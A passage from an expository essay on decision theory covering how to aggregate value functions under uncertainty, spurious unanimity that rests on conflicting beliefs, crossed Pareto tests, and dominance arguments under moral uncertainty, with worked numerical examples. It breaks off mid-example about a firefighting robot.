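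The objection matters less for an agent that is uncertain about its values, since the theorem holds whatever the numbers measure. But premise 1 still requires the agent to use each function's expected value. A function that recorded decibels of noise might not meet this requirement, because a small chance of a deafening noise could matter more than its effect on the average would imply.

### Sets of weights

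An agent can also admit a range of weights and rank one option above another only if the first ranks higher under every admitted weight. Danan and colleagues prove that if each value function ranks all the options, an agent that gives up completeness but keeps the other premises must rank options this way, using a convex set of weights. The ranking is complete if the set has only one member, and it contains only the unanimous verdicts if the set includes all non-negative weights.

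The table compares three options with the pasture, using income and quiet alone. The car park gains 2 on income and loses 4 on quiet.

| Admitted weights on income | Orchard | Houses | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (unanimity) | better | unranked | unranked |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | better | better | unranked |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | better | better | worse |

A planner who is sure only that the right weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7 can build the houses without choosing an exact weight. This amounts to applying the unanimity rule to two new value functions, one for each end of the range. The guarantee now covers every mixture within the range, but building the houses is still a loss of 3 points if quiet is all that matters.

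The same theorem covers members who are undecided. Suppose one of a council's two members cares only about income, while the other cares about either quiet or the yearly fair and can't say which. Each member has a set of value functions, and so does the council. Danan and colleagues show that if the council respects its members' unanimous verdicts, each function in its set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. The proof uses the cones of preferred directions in Nau's geometry. Any direction that lies in every member's cone must also lie in the council's, which limits the functions the council can use. The result needs a technical condition, which always holds when each member's set is generated by finitely many functions. Without it, a function in the council's set may be only a limit of weighted sums.

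The weights may also depend on which functions the council picks. The council could admit 3/4 income plus 1/4 quiet, and 1/4 income plus 3/4 fair, but not 3/4 income plus 1/4 fair. In that case, separate lists of the weights and the members' possible functions are not enough to describe the council's position.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, need even fewer assumptions, dropping completeness and continuity and keeping only independence. One example is a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable and cares about money only as a tiebreaker. These preferences can be represented by a list of numbers but not by a single number. For finitely many members, the overall rating is still a sum of the members' ratings, with lists in place of numbers. With infinitely many members, such as all future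 generations, it is still linear in the members' ratings but may not be an ordinary sum.

### When members reserve judgment

Under the theorem of Danan and colleagues, the council may be more decisive than its members. Suppose both members are unsure whether income or quiet matters, so neither can rank the houses against the pasture. The council could still adopt a weight of 0.6 on income and build the houses. That choice does not contradict a unanimous verdict, because the members have not reached one about the houses.

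Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, argue that the members do agree that neither option is at least as good as the other. They propose a condition, Pareto\*, under which the group must not rate one lottery at least as high as another if no member does. The condition blocks the council's decision to build.

They prove that, provided all the members' functions agree on the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes, the condition holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group's set contains some weighted sum of the functions picked. If we pick quiet for both councillors, the group's set must contain quiet, and the same goes for income. So the group can't discard a function that every member considers possible. If all members have the same set, and the group also respects their unanimous verdicts, the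 group must have that set too.

Pareto\* doesn't always preserve hesitation. If one councillor is sure that only income matters and the other is sure that only quiet matters, the first rates the houses higher, so the condition doesn't apply and the council may use any weight. An agent with the same two functions can reach different conclusions depending on whether it treats them as the definite values of two people or as a doubt that everyone shares.

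Pareto\* would even let the council with one undecided member follow income alone and ignore the other member. McCarthy and colleagues use an axiom that rules this out. With a wide enough range of options, it amounts to the rule that the group can't compare two options if one member can't compare them and everyone else is indifferent between them.

### Rankings that nearly respect unanimity

Real agents may occasionally overrule their value functions, by mistake or because a loss seems too small to matter. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that such an agent's own function u is still close to a weighted sum of the value functions. Suppose that whenever x scores at least as high as y on every value function, x scores at most ε lower than y on u. Then some weighted sum with no negative weights, plus a constant, differs from u by at most ε/2 on every lottery.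 The converse also holds. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from u to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

An example is the planner who scores the pasture 0, the orchard 1 and the houses 5. This planner's worst violation is preferring a one-in-four chance of the houses, which scores 1.25, to the orchard, which scores 1, so ε = 0.25. The nearest weighted sum puts no weight on quiet and equals 1.25 times the income gain, minus 0.125. It gives the pasture −0.125, the orchard 1.125 and the houses 4.875, each 0.125 away from the planner's score.

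An agent that ranks everything and respects unanimity only approximately therefore still has to choose weights. But this result is informative only if ε is small relative to the full range of u. Here ε is 5 percent of the range, which runs from 0 to 5. A planner who cared only about the view from the church tower could satisfy the condition with ε equal to the full range, and the condition would then not constrain how the planner treats income or quiet. The agent's choices can also differ from those of the nearest weighted sum when two options score within ε of each other.

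Nascimento also considers an agent that has a complete ranking but commits to preferring one option to another only when every function scores it higher by at least that function's threshold. With finitely many outcomes, u is again a weighted sum plus a leftover term. The leftover term varies by no more than the sum of the thresholds, each multiplied by its function's weight. With thresholds of half a point and weights of 2 on income and 1 on quiet, it varies by at most 1.5 points. This bound is harder to use because it depends on the unknown weights.

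Neither result applies to an agent that tolerates small losses but doesn't rank everything by expected value, such as a planner who accepts any change that lowers no value function by more than 0.06 points. Several such losses can add up to one the planner would reject in a single step, so the planner's approvals don't form a consistent ranking.

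## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

When value functions use different probabilities, which Harsanyi's theorem rules out, they can all approve an act for reasons that cannot all be right.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85 percent sure he will win. Each therefore expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so the unanimity rule approves the duel.

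Let p be the probability that the first man wins. Fighting is good for him only if p is above 5/6, and good for his opponent only if p is below 1/6, so no single probability makes it good for both. The two values add up to −4 whoever wins.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs spurious unanimity. His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear and believe the bridge will end it. The others treasure the old way of life and believe the bridge will bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but the second group would oppose it if they shared the first group's forecast. Mongin argues that an observer who relies only on people's preferences and their reasons has no case for the bridge,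 because the reasons conflict, and no case against it either.

This problem comes from conflicting beliefs, not from differences in taste alone. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so swapping fruit benefits both, and neither is mistaken. Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at 2/3 and Bill puts it at 1/3, so both expect to gain, but the bet only moves a dollar from one to the other.

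Mongin shows that even a slight difference in beliefs can produce this kind of agreement. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a dry summer at 30 percent and Ben puts it at 32 percent. They also have a random device that lights up with probability 0.28. For Ana, the chance of a dry summer or a light is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.28 = 0.496, and for Ben it is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.28 = 0.510. If Ana wants houses on the pasture and Ben wants an orchard, both will prefer "orchard if it is dry or the light comes on, houses otherwise" to the reverse.

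### One agent with several outlooks

Agreement can also rest on conflicting beliefs within a single agent. An agent's taste is the numbers it gives to outcomes, and its belief is the probabilities it gives to events. A taste and a belief together determine the expected value of every act, so each pair is a value function, and an admissible set can consist of such pairs.

Suppose the town is considering a bridge to a city across the river. A business adviser cares about income and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that many visitors will come. A residents' adviser cares about quiet and puts that chance at 20 percent. Many visitors would raise income by 4 and lower quiet by 6. With few visitors, upkeep would lower income by 2, and a new walk would raise quiet by 2. The table shows the expected gain from the bridge for each combination of taste and belief.

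| Taste | 80% chance of many visitors | 20% chance of many visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Quiet | −4.4 | 0.4 |

Both advisers approve the bridge, with gains of 2.8 and 0.4. But the residents' adviser could be right about what matters while the business adviser is right about the visitors, in which case the bridge produces a loss of 4.4. The rule's guarantee then fails because the set doesn't include that pair of values and beliefs.

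The planner can fix this by testing every taste with every belief. The bridge then fails two of these tests. Testing every combination also makes the guarantee's first premise easier to satisfy, because no single adviser has to be right about both taste and probabilities. The true taste must still be on the list of tastes, and the true probabilities must be on the list of beliefs or be a mixture of the beliefs listed.

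Crossing is unnecessary if the planner has good reason to think that one adviser is right about everything, but skill at predicting visitor numbers is usually no evidence about whether quiet matters. Crossing also changes nothing for an agent with one taste and many beliefs, like the donor in the debate about cluelessness, because every possible pair of belief and taste is already in the set.

### What crossing costs

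Crossing tastes with beliefs enlarges the admissible set, so it usually shrinks the set of approved acts. Suppose there are two tastes and two states of the world, and an act's gain for each taste in each state is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. Then 25 percent of acts are improvements under both uncrossed pairs. If the two beliefs put the chance of the first state at 80 and 20 percent, about 11 percent are improvements under all four pairs. If the beliefs are 55 and 45 percent, about 22 percent are, so crossing rules out fewer acts when the beliefs are closer.

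*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes the crossed test for groups of people, which involves n² inequalities for n people. The test blocks every bet between people who start with no risk, but it still allows risk sharing, as in the paper's example of a start-up. Agnes has an idea that needs $1 million and would bring in $10 million if it succeeds. She thinks success is 90 percent likely, while the investor Barry thinks it is 30 percent likely. Barry pays the $1 million in return for half of the $9 million profit. He gains on average if the chance of success is above about 18 percent, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero, so the deal passes with either belief.

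In another example, Ada must work 16 hours a day for three years to make her company succeed. Those years would cost her the equivalent of $2 million, and her half of the profit is worth that only if the chance of success is above 44 percent. She thinks it is 90 percent, but her investor, Babbage, thinks it is 30 percent. The crossed test rejects the deal because it is bad for Ada by Babbage's estimate.

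That seems too strict if Ada knows her business better than Babbage does. When the parties are people, there is also a case for letting them take risks based on their own judgment. But a planner who wants to guarantee that nobody loses on average has to take seriously the possibility that Babbage is right.

### Other ways to restrict unanimity

Economists have proposed several other tests. Each one counts unanimous approval only under certain conditions:

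| Condition for counting approval | Duel | Agnes and Barry | Ada and Babbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | approved | approved | approved |
| Some single belief would make everyone gain | rejected | approved | approved |
| Everyone gains under every member's belief (crossed test) | rejected | approved | rejected |
| Everyone agrees on the probabilities | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Everyone has the same taste for the possible outcomes | not covered | not covered | not covered |

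Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend the single-belief condition as a minimal change. Nobody has to hold the single belief, and a regulator can apply the test without knowing what anyone believes. The drawback is that two gambles can pass the test separately but fail it together. Suppose Ana takes a gamble that is good for her only if rain is likely, and Ben takes one that is good for him only if rain is unlikely. Each gamble affects one person, so each passes. Together they fail, like the duel, because no single belief supports both.

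*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* proves a theorem about this kind of inconsistency. If a regulator allows trades between people with the same beliefs, allows any combination of unrelated trades of that kind, and allows each part of any combination of unrelated trades it allows, then it must allow every trade. An agent that applies one fixed list of crossed pairs to every act avoids this result by giving up the first condition. It may block a trade between two people with the same beliefs because a third person's belief makes the trade look bad.

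The 2004 duel paper uses the agreed-probabilities condition, which covers only acts whose relevant probabilities everyone agrees on. Its main theorem is that if society is indifferent between two such acts whenever all its members are, then society's taste must be a weighted sum of its members' tastes and its belief a weighted sum of their beliefs, with belief weights that add up to 1. This recovers Harsanyi's result for people who disagree about the facts, but the condition does not directly apply to most real policies, because people rarely agree on all the relevant probabilities.

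Even when people agree, they may be wrong for different reasons. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) discuss this problem, known as complementary ignorance, in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. Suppose a spring lies under one of four fields, each equally likely at first. Ana learns that it is under field 1 or 2, and Ben learns that it is under field 1 or 3. Drilling in fields 2 and 3 gains 3 if it finds the spring and loses 1 if it doesn't. Both think the chance of finding it is one half, so both expect a gain of 1. If they pooled what they know, they would realise that the spring is under field 1 and that drilling in fields 2 and 3 is certain to lose 1.

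The crossed test also approves the drilling, because the true belief is not a mixture of Ana's and Ben's. The remedy in this case is to combine the evidence before applying any test. Pivato and Tchouante point out that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to check that they agree also knows enough to combine the evidence.

### Why one planner cannot respect every agreement

Each of the tests above lets a planner overrule some unanimous preferences. A planner who never does so faces a series of impossibility results. In *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016), the planner, like Bewley's agent, has one taste and a set of beliefs, and prefers one act to another only if every belief in the set favors the first. The planner must also respect every preference that all the members share.

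Suppose France thinks that the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy is between 10 and 50 percent, while Britain thinks it is between 40 and 60 percent. If the European Commission gives weight to both countries' tastes, it may use only beliefs that both find plausible, from 40 to 50 percent. The reason is as follows:

1. Take an act that affects only France, which gains 9 if warming reaches 4°C and loses 1 otherwise. If p is the chance of that much warming, France's expected gain is 10p − 1.
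2. This is never negative when p is at least 10 percent, so France accepts the act. Britain is indifferent, so the Commission must accept it too.
3. The Commission would reject the act if it used any p below 10 percent, so it cannot use one.
4. Other acts that affect only France rule out every p above 50 percent, and acts that affect only Britain rule out every p below 40 or above 60 percent.

If France's range were 10 to 30 percent, no belief would be left, and the Commission would have to give one country no weight. If every member has a single precise belief and no two members share the same belief, one member's preferences decide everything.

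Danan and colleagues avoid this by requiring the planner to respect unanimity only when everyone values the possible outcomes in the same way. The planner can then always give weight to everyone, and may use any belief from 10 to 60 percent. The planner gets much weaker guidance, however, because the range is wider and the condition covers few acts.

Overlapping ranges may not be enough if some beliefs are more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives each belief a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible beliefs and higher for less plausible ones. A person accepts an act if its expected loss under each belief is no more than that belief's penalty. The planner can give weight to everyone only if some belief has a penalty of zero for every person. If France's most plausible figure is 45 percent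 and Britain's is 46 percent, the planner must ignore one country, however similar their views are otherwise.

A shared set of beliefs doesn't always help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies the condition Pareto\* from the previous section, under which a group must not rate one option at least as high as another if no member does. Suppose a reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the chance of state A is between 20 and 80 percent. At 80 percent, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so she can't say that the status quo, worth 0, is at least as good as the reform. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 if the chance is 20 percent. Pareto\* therefore forbids the group to rate the status quo at least as high as the reform. But the reform lowers the sum of their values by 40 in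 both states, so a planner who weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

Under Pareto\*, the planner can provably give weight to several people only if they all have the same single, precise belief. Otherwise the planner must follow one person's taste. Ann and Bob have the same set of beliefs but hesitate for conflicting reasons, so their agreement is again spurious unanimity.

These results concern planners with a single taste. An agent that keeps a set of uncrossed pairs can respect every agreement among them, but then it approves the duel. An agent that crosses the pairs overrules some agreements, and Kurata and Nakamura show that this is enough to remove the impossibility. A planner that must respect only preferences that hold for every taste under every member's beliefs can give weight to everyone. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*,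 had proposed a similar condition for people with precise beliefs.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Some groups may prefer to act on their conflicting beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two nations, that build one machine to act for both. They want a policy that no other policy beats for both of them when each judges by its own beliefs. If the machine can randomise, such a policy, like an undominated plan, maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected values.

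When the machine observes something, it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to the observation, because the party's expected value from then on counts in the weighted sum of the parties' expected values only in proportion to that probability. If both parties have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the weights stay in the same proportion and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

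In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always weights their utilities equally, it splits the cake, and each gets 20. Suppose instead that the weights shift in proportion to the probability each person gave to the color the robot sees. If the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it. If the cake looks green, Bob gets all of it. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to splitting the cake.

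The shift can be large even when the parties nearly agree. If one party gives a probability of 60 percent to each of ten observations and the other gives 50 percent, weights that started equal become about 86 and 14 percent. The party that forecast badly will then want to leave, so this agreement, like David and John's contract, has to be binding.

This is a bet, and it fails the crossed test, since Alice's taste with Bob's belief gives 0.1 × 30 = 3. Whether that is a good reason to avoid it depends on whose values are at stake. Two nations that know each other's views and still disagree may reasonably accept the bet, especially if they would otherwise build competing machines. Critch's result does not determine the starting weights, though, and a policy that serves only one party can also be optimal in this sense. The parties may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

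Shifting weights make much less sense for a single planner. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to the business adviser's pair and the residents' adviser's pair, builds the bridge, and sees many visitors arrive. The weight on income then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Critch notes that this update treats facts about the world as evidence about what one ought to value. If the planner instead starts with equal weights on all four combinations of the advisers' beliefs and values, the visitors' arrival shifts weight from one belief to the other but leaves the weights on income and quiet at one half.

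## Dominance under moral uncertainty

The value functions in an admissible set can also be rival moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use "moral uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about moral questions rather than questions of fact. In one of their examples, Alice has £20, which would pay for a restaurant meal or for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but not how strong people's obligations to distant strangers are.

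Alice could treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a well-known case about a doctor with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A relieves the complaint. One of drugs B and C cures it completely and the other kills the patient, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certainly not the best of the three, because missing a complete cure is a small loss compared with risking the patient's death.

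To apply the same reasoning to morality, an agent gives each moral theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to that theory. For each option, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this policy, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, as the default.

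The total mixes units from different theories, so the agent needs intertheoretic comparisons, which work like exchange rates between currencies. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that moral theories typically don't supply them. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. In a world of 8 billion people, one more unit of well-being raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If the agent treats a unit of each as equal, the average theory will almost never affect a decision, and any other rate looks arbitrary.

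### Agreement at every exchange rate

An agent can apply dominance across moral theories without comparing amounts of value between them. The agent chooses x over y if x is at least as good on every theory the agent finds credible and better on at least one. This is the weak form of the unanimity rule, with y as the default.

Dominance is also the same as requiring x to have higher expected choiceworthiness than y at every possible exchange rate. A theory's credence multiplied by its exchange rate acts as its weight, like the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, so if any theory rates x below y, a high enough exchange rate for that theory makes x worse overall.

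A theory with a credence of one in a million can block an option just as easily as one with a credence of one half.

Suppose an act is worth +5 on theory A and −1 on theory B, and an agent has equal credence in both. If one unit on B is worth r units on A, the expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × r, which is positive only when r is below 5. An agent who is sure that r is below 5 can therefore take the act without knowing the exact rate, but an agent who considers every rate possible cannot. Raising the credence in A to 90 percent raises the limit to 45, but the expected gain is still negative at higher rates.

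### Where a rate could come from

Ted Lockhart proposed setting the exchange rate between theories separately for each choice, so that the gap between the best and worst options is equally large on every theory. But the rate then depends on which options are available, and Tarsney notes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that this can require an agent to choose something that is worse on every theory.

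A very bad option on the menu can make a theory's other losses look small, as the airport did for the houses. If the weights change between decisions, we can then approve two acts that together are a loss on every theory, as happened with the pasture and the main square.

Tarsney instead looks for something the theories have in common. In his example, Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. If both of her theories value pleasure equally, their values can be compared in units of pleasure. Suppose Clara has a 70 percent credence that beauty matters, and can give up 3 units of pleasure for an amount of beauty that would be worth 5 units if it matters. The trade loses 3 units if only pleasure matters and gains 2 if beauty matters too, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The trade fails dominance over theories because it is a loss on one of them.

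This method fails if the two theories disagree about what makes pleasure valuable, since they may then value it to different degrees. It also gives little help to someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing. If that person concluded that killing one person is acceptable only to save at least seven, it is hard to see why the number should be seven rather than six or twelve.

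Some philosophers avoid exchange rates by following whichever theory they find most credible. Gustafsson shows that this can also produce a plan that is worse on every theory. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60 percent, but doesn't yet know which one. The agent will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other.

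An agent who follows the favourite theory will take the risky option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favour it, so the plan's expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is also 3.4 if the second theory is true. The safe option is worth 4 on both theories, so taking it is the better plan whichever theory is true.

Gustafsson argues that an adequate policy must not lead an agent to choose a plan that another plan dominates in this way, and suggests that avoiding such plans may be the closest an agent can get to maximising expected value without exchange rates. Once the agent has heard the argument, neither option dominates the other, so the agent must apply dominance to the whole plan before hearing it.

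### Vegetarianism, abortion and charity

Several arguments in applied ethics rely on dominance. Avoiding meat, for example, seems to be the safe choice because it is almost certainly permissible, while eating meat may be seriously wrong. Some philosophers make the same argument about abortion. Dan Moller calls this pattern an asymmetry of moral risk.

In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) doubts that these are true cases of dominance. Someone may have strong personal reasons for an abortion, or may enjoy eating meat. On any theory that counts those reasons, the risky option can be better overall. Counting only moral reasons would restore the dominance, but this assumes that moral reasons always override personal ones, which is controversial.

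MacAskill also objects that moral issues interact. A person who takes one moral view seriously should usually take related views seriously too, and these may favour the opposite choice. For example, farming brings animals into existence, so if it is good to create animals with lives worth living, there is a moral reason to buy meat from farms that treat their animals well. Someone with any credence in that view cannot use dominance to rule out all meat. Pure dominance is therefore rare, and most of these arguments need exchange rates.

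Tarsney considers charity a better case, because two gifts of the same size cost the donor the same. His example is a billionaire who gives $1 million a year to a local art museum and could instead give it to a health project in a poor country. Tarsney finds it obvious that there is more reason to support the health project. But if the donor gives any credence to a theory that puts local culture first, or has doubts about the long-run effects of saving lives, the museum may be better on at least one theory the donor gives some credence to.

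### Nihilism

Dominance over theories seems most likely to work against theories that don't rank options. According to moral nihilism, nothing is better or worse than anything else. The philosopher Jacob Ross imagines someone with a 99 percent credence in nihilism and a 1 percent credence in a theory on which it is better to send a runaway trolley to the left. Since nihilism gives no reason to send it to the right, Ross concludes that the person should send it left.

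MacAskill found a problem with one way of stating the principle behind this argument. Suppose the agent should choose x over y whenever some credible theory favours x and none favours y. Now take three options and three theories, each of which ranks one pair and cannot compare the remaining option with either member of that pair:

| Theory | Ranks | Cannot compare with either |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A above B | C |
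| 2 | B above C | A |
| 3 | C above A | B |

Only one theory ranks each pair, so the principle favours A over B, B over C, and C over A in a cycle. The unanimity rule avoids this cycle if the agent represents each incomplete theory by a set of value functions. Theory 1, for example, becomes a set in which some functions rate C above both other options and some rate it below both. Each swap among the three options is then worse according to at least one function, so the rule rejects it.

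MacAskill's own solution is to require that the remaining theories rate the two options as equally good. But this also blocks Ross's argument, because nihilists deny that options have any value, including equal value. Tarsney repairs the argument with a definition from the philosopher John Broome, on which two options are equally good if neither is better than the other and everything better or worse than one is also better or worse than the other. Under nihilism, nothing is better or worse than anything else, so all options count as equally good. In the table, theory 1 does not make A and C equal, because A is better than B and C isn't. The cycle therefore doesn't arise, and nihilism works like a value function that gives every option the same number.

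Tarsney then raises a harder problem. The dominance principle is itself a claim about what people ought to do. On an extreme form of nihilism, only physical things exist and no such claim is true. Someone with 99 percent credence in that view can have at most 1 percent credence in the dominance principle, so it is unclear why they should follow it. They could reply that they have nothing to lose by following it, but that reply is itself a dominance argument.

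Tarsney thinks any solution must treat the dominance principle as binding even on people who don't believe it. Ross avoids the problem by considering only nihilists who accept that a person who believed in moral reasons ought to act on them. Tarsney finds this version of nihilism less plausible.

### Acts beyond duty

A supererogatory act is good but goes beyond duty. Suppose a donor is certain that giving some money to charity is either required or supererogatory. If giving is required, keeping the money is wrong, and if giving is supererogatory, keeping the money is permissible but giving is still better. Giving therefore dominates keeping, and Tarsney argues that rationality requires the donor to give.

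The argument works only if the gift is better overall, counting the cost to the donor. Tarsney thinks most people see ordinary generosity this way, though not extreme self-sacrifice. If the donor has any credence in a theory on which the two options cannot be compared, dominance doesn't apply, and Broome's definition doesn't help.

Some accounts of supererogation also conflict with the dominance principle itself. On one account, people may rationally do what is best for themselves even when they have more reason overall to do something else. A donor with a 60 percent credence in this account can have at most a 40 percent credence in the dominance principle. Tarsney replies that people are rationally required to do what they have most reason to do, and regards this as a basic conceptual truth.

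On an account that Tarsney finds more plausible, donors have the power to set aside some of their reasons for giving. Which option has the stronger reasons then depends on what the donor chooses:

| Choice | If giving is required | If the donor may set reasons aside |
|---|---|---|
| Give | stronger reasons to give | stronger reasons to give |
| Keep the money | stronger reasons to give | stronger reasons to keep |

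Tarsney revises the dominance principle to compare options by whether the agent is certain to have done what the stronger reasons support. The revised principle still requires the gift, because only a donor who gives has that certainty. The donor should keep giving as long as it is certain that another gift would not make things worse overall. This is less demanding than Peter Singer's view that people should give until giving more would harm them as much as it helps others, because duties to the donor's family may count against giving well before that point.

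### Whether dominance can stand on its own

Tarsney concludes that, strictly speaking, no option ever dominates another across all credible theories. He thinks people should give at least some tiny credence to any moral claim that is not a matter of logic or definition. They should therefore have some credence in a theory on which giving to charity is worse than keeping the money, such as the view that people ought to serve only their own interests.

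Tarsney still considers dominance useful as an approximation to a fuller theory, such as one based on expected value. If every theory that opposes an option is very unlikely, almost any reasonable method for handling moral uncertainty will recommend that option.

The approximation still needs a limit on exchange rates, but the limit can be loose. If the credence in theory B is only 0.1 percent, the act worth +5 on A and −1 on B has a positive expected value at every rate below 4,995. The agent doesn't need to know the rate, but must be willing to rule out higher ones. An absolute prohibition is harder to handle, because no finite gain can make up for breaking it, however unlikely the prohibition is to be real.

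### Absolute duties

Some people believe in absolute duties but can't be sure when they apply. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney shows how they can be helped by stochastic dominance, the test used earlier to compare incomes from the pasture threshold by threshold. In his example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint a house that afternoon. This person believes that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss of pleasure.

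If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table shows the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, if the chance that there was a promise is exactly one half.

| Choice | Breaking a promise | Painting without a promise | Game without a promise | Keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

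Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so it stochastically dominates the game. If the chance of a promise were 40 percent, painting would have a 40 percent chance of doing at least as well as going to the game when no promise was made, compared with 60 percent for going to the game. Painting therefore dominates only if the chance of a promise is at least one half. The threshold would be the same if the game were worth 2,000, because only the order of the four outcomes matters.

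The result depends on treating a kept promise as better than any pleasure. If keeping a promise merely avoids a wrong, painting is worth 5 either way. Then, unless the promise is certain, going to the game has some chance of turning out better than painting, so painting does not dominate.

Such thresholds also create a problem when risks add up. Two acts that each have an independent 30 percent chance of breaking a promise are both below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them breaks a promise is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent, which is above it. Tarsney offers a solution but concedes that it is intuitively imperfect.

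### When hedging conflicts with dominance

With fixed credences and exchange rates, maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects an option that is worse than another available option on every theory, because expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum with positive weights. Maximising it can still conflict with dominance in other ways. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counterexample to this policy and to a larger family of similar policies, and attributes the problem to the assumption that intertheoretic comparisons are meaningful.

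Disagreement about risk can create a conflict. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories that agree on the value of saving any number of lives for certain. One is risk-neutral and rates a gamble by the average number of lives saved. The other is risk-averse and rates it by averaging the square roots of the numbers saved, then squaring the result.

There is an even chance that a flood will come. If it does, a safe plan saves 40 people, and a risky plan is equally likely to save 100 people or nobody. If no flood comes, the plans make no difference. The table gives the plans' ratings when the agent evaluates them after the flood has come and when it evaluates them beforehand.

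| Plan | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, after the flood has come | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Risky, after the flood has come | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Safe, beforehand | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Risky, beforehand | 25 | 6.25 | 15.6 |

The agent prefers the safe plan if the flood comes and is indifferent if it doesn't, but prefers the risky plan beforehand. This violates the principle that an agent should choose an option that is at least as good as the alternative in every possible state and better in at least one.

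MacAskill and colleagues reply to Nissan-Rozen that someone unsure how averse to risk to be should not find this kind of dominance plausible. That is a fair response, but the agent could also keep the principle by adding the number of lives to its square root at some exchange rate and maximising the expected total. But no rate makes the two quantities equal for every number of lives, so the agent would have to give up the idea that the two theories agree about outcomes that are certain.

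An agent can also reject a conclusion that all its theories support. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that an agent's credence in a theory should depend on how reliable the theory is for each action. They describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

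The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences otherwise. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, and 4 and 3 under the two-level theory, so the left room is better by one point under both.

The robot has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its rating relies on them, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1:

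1. Both ratings of the left room rely on calculation, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2.
2. For the right room, the two-level theory relies on a simple rule about saving lives, so only act utilitarianism loses credence. The credences become 0.13 and 0.87, and the average is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61.

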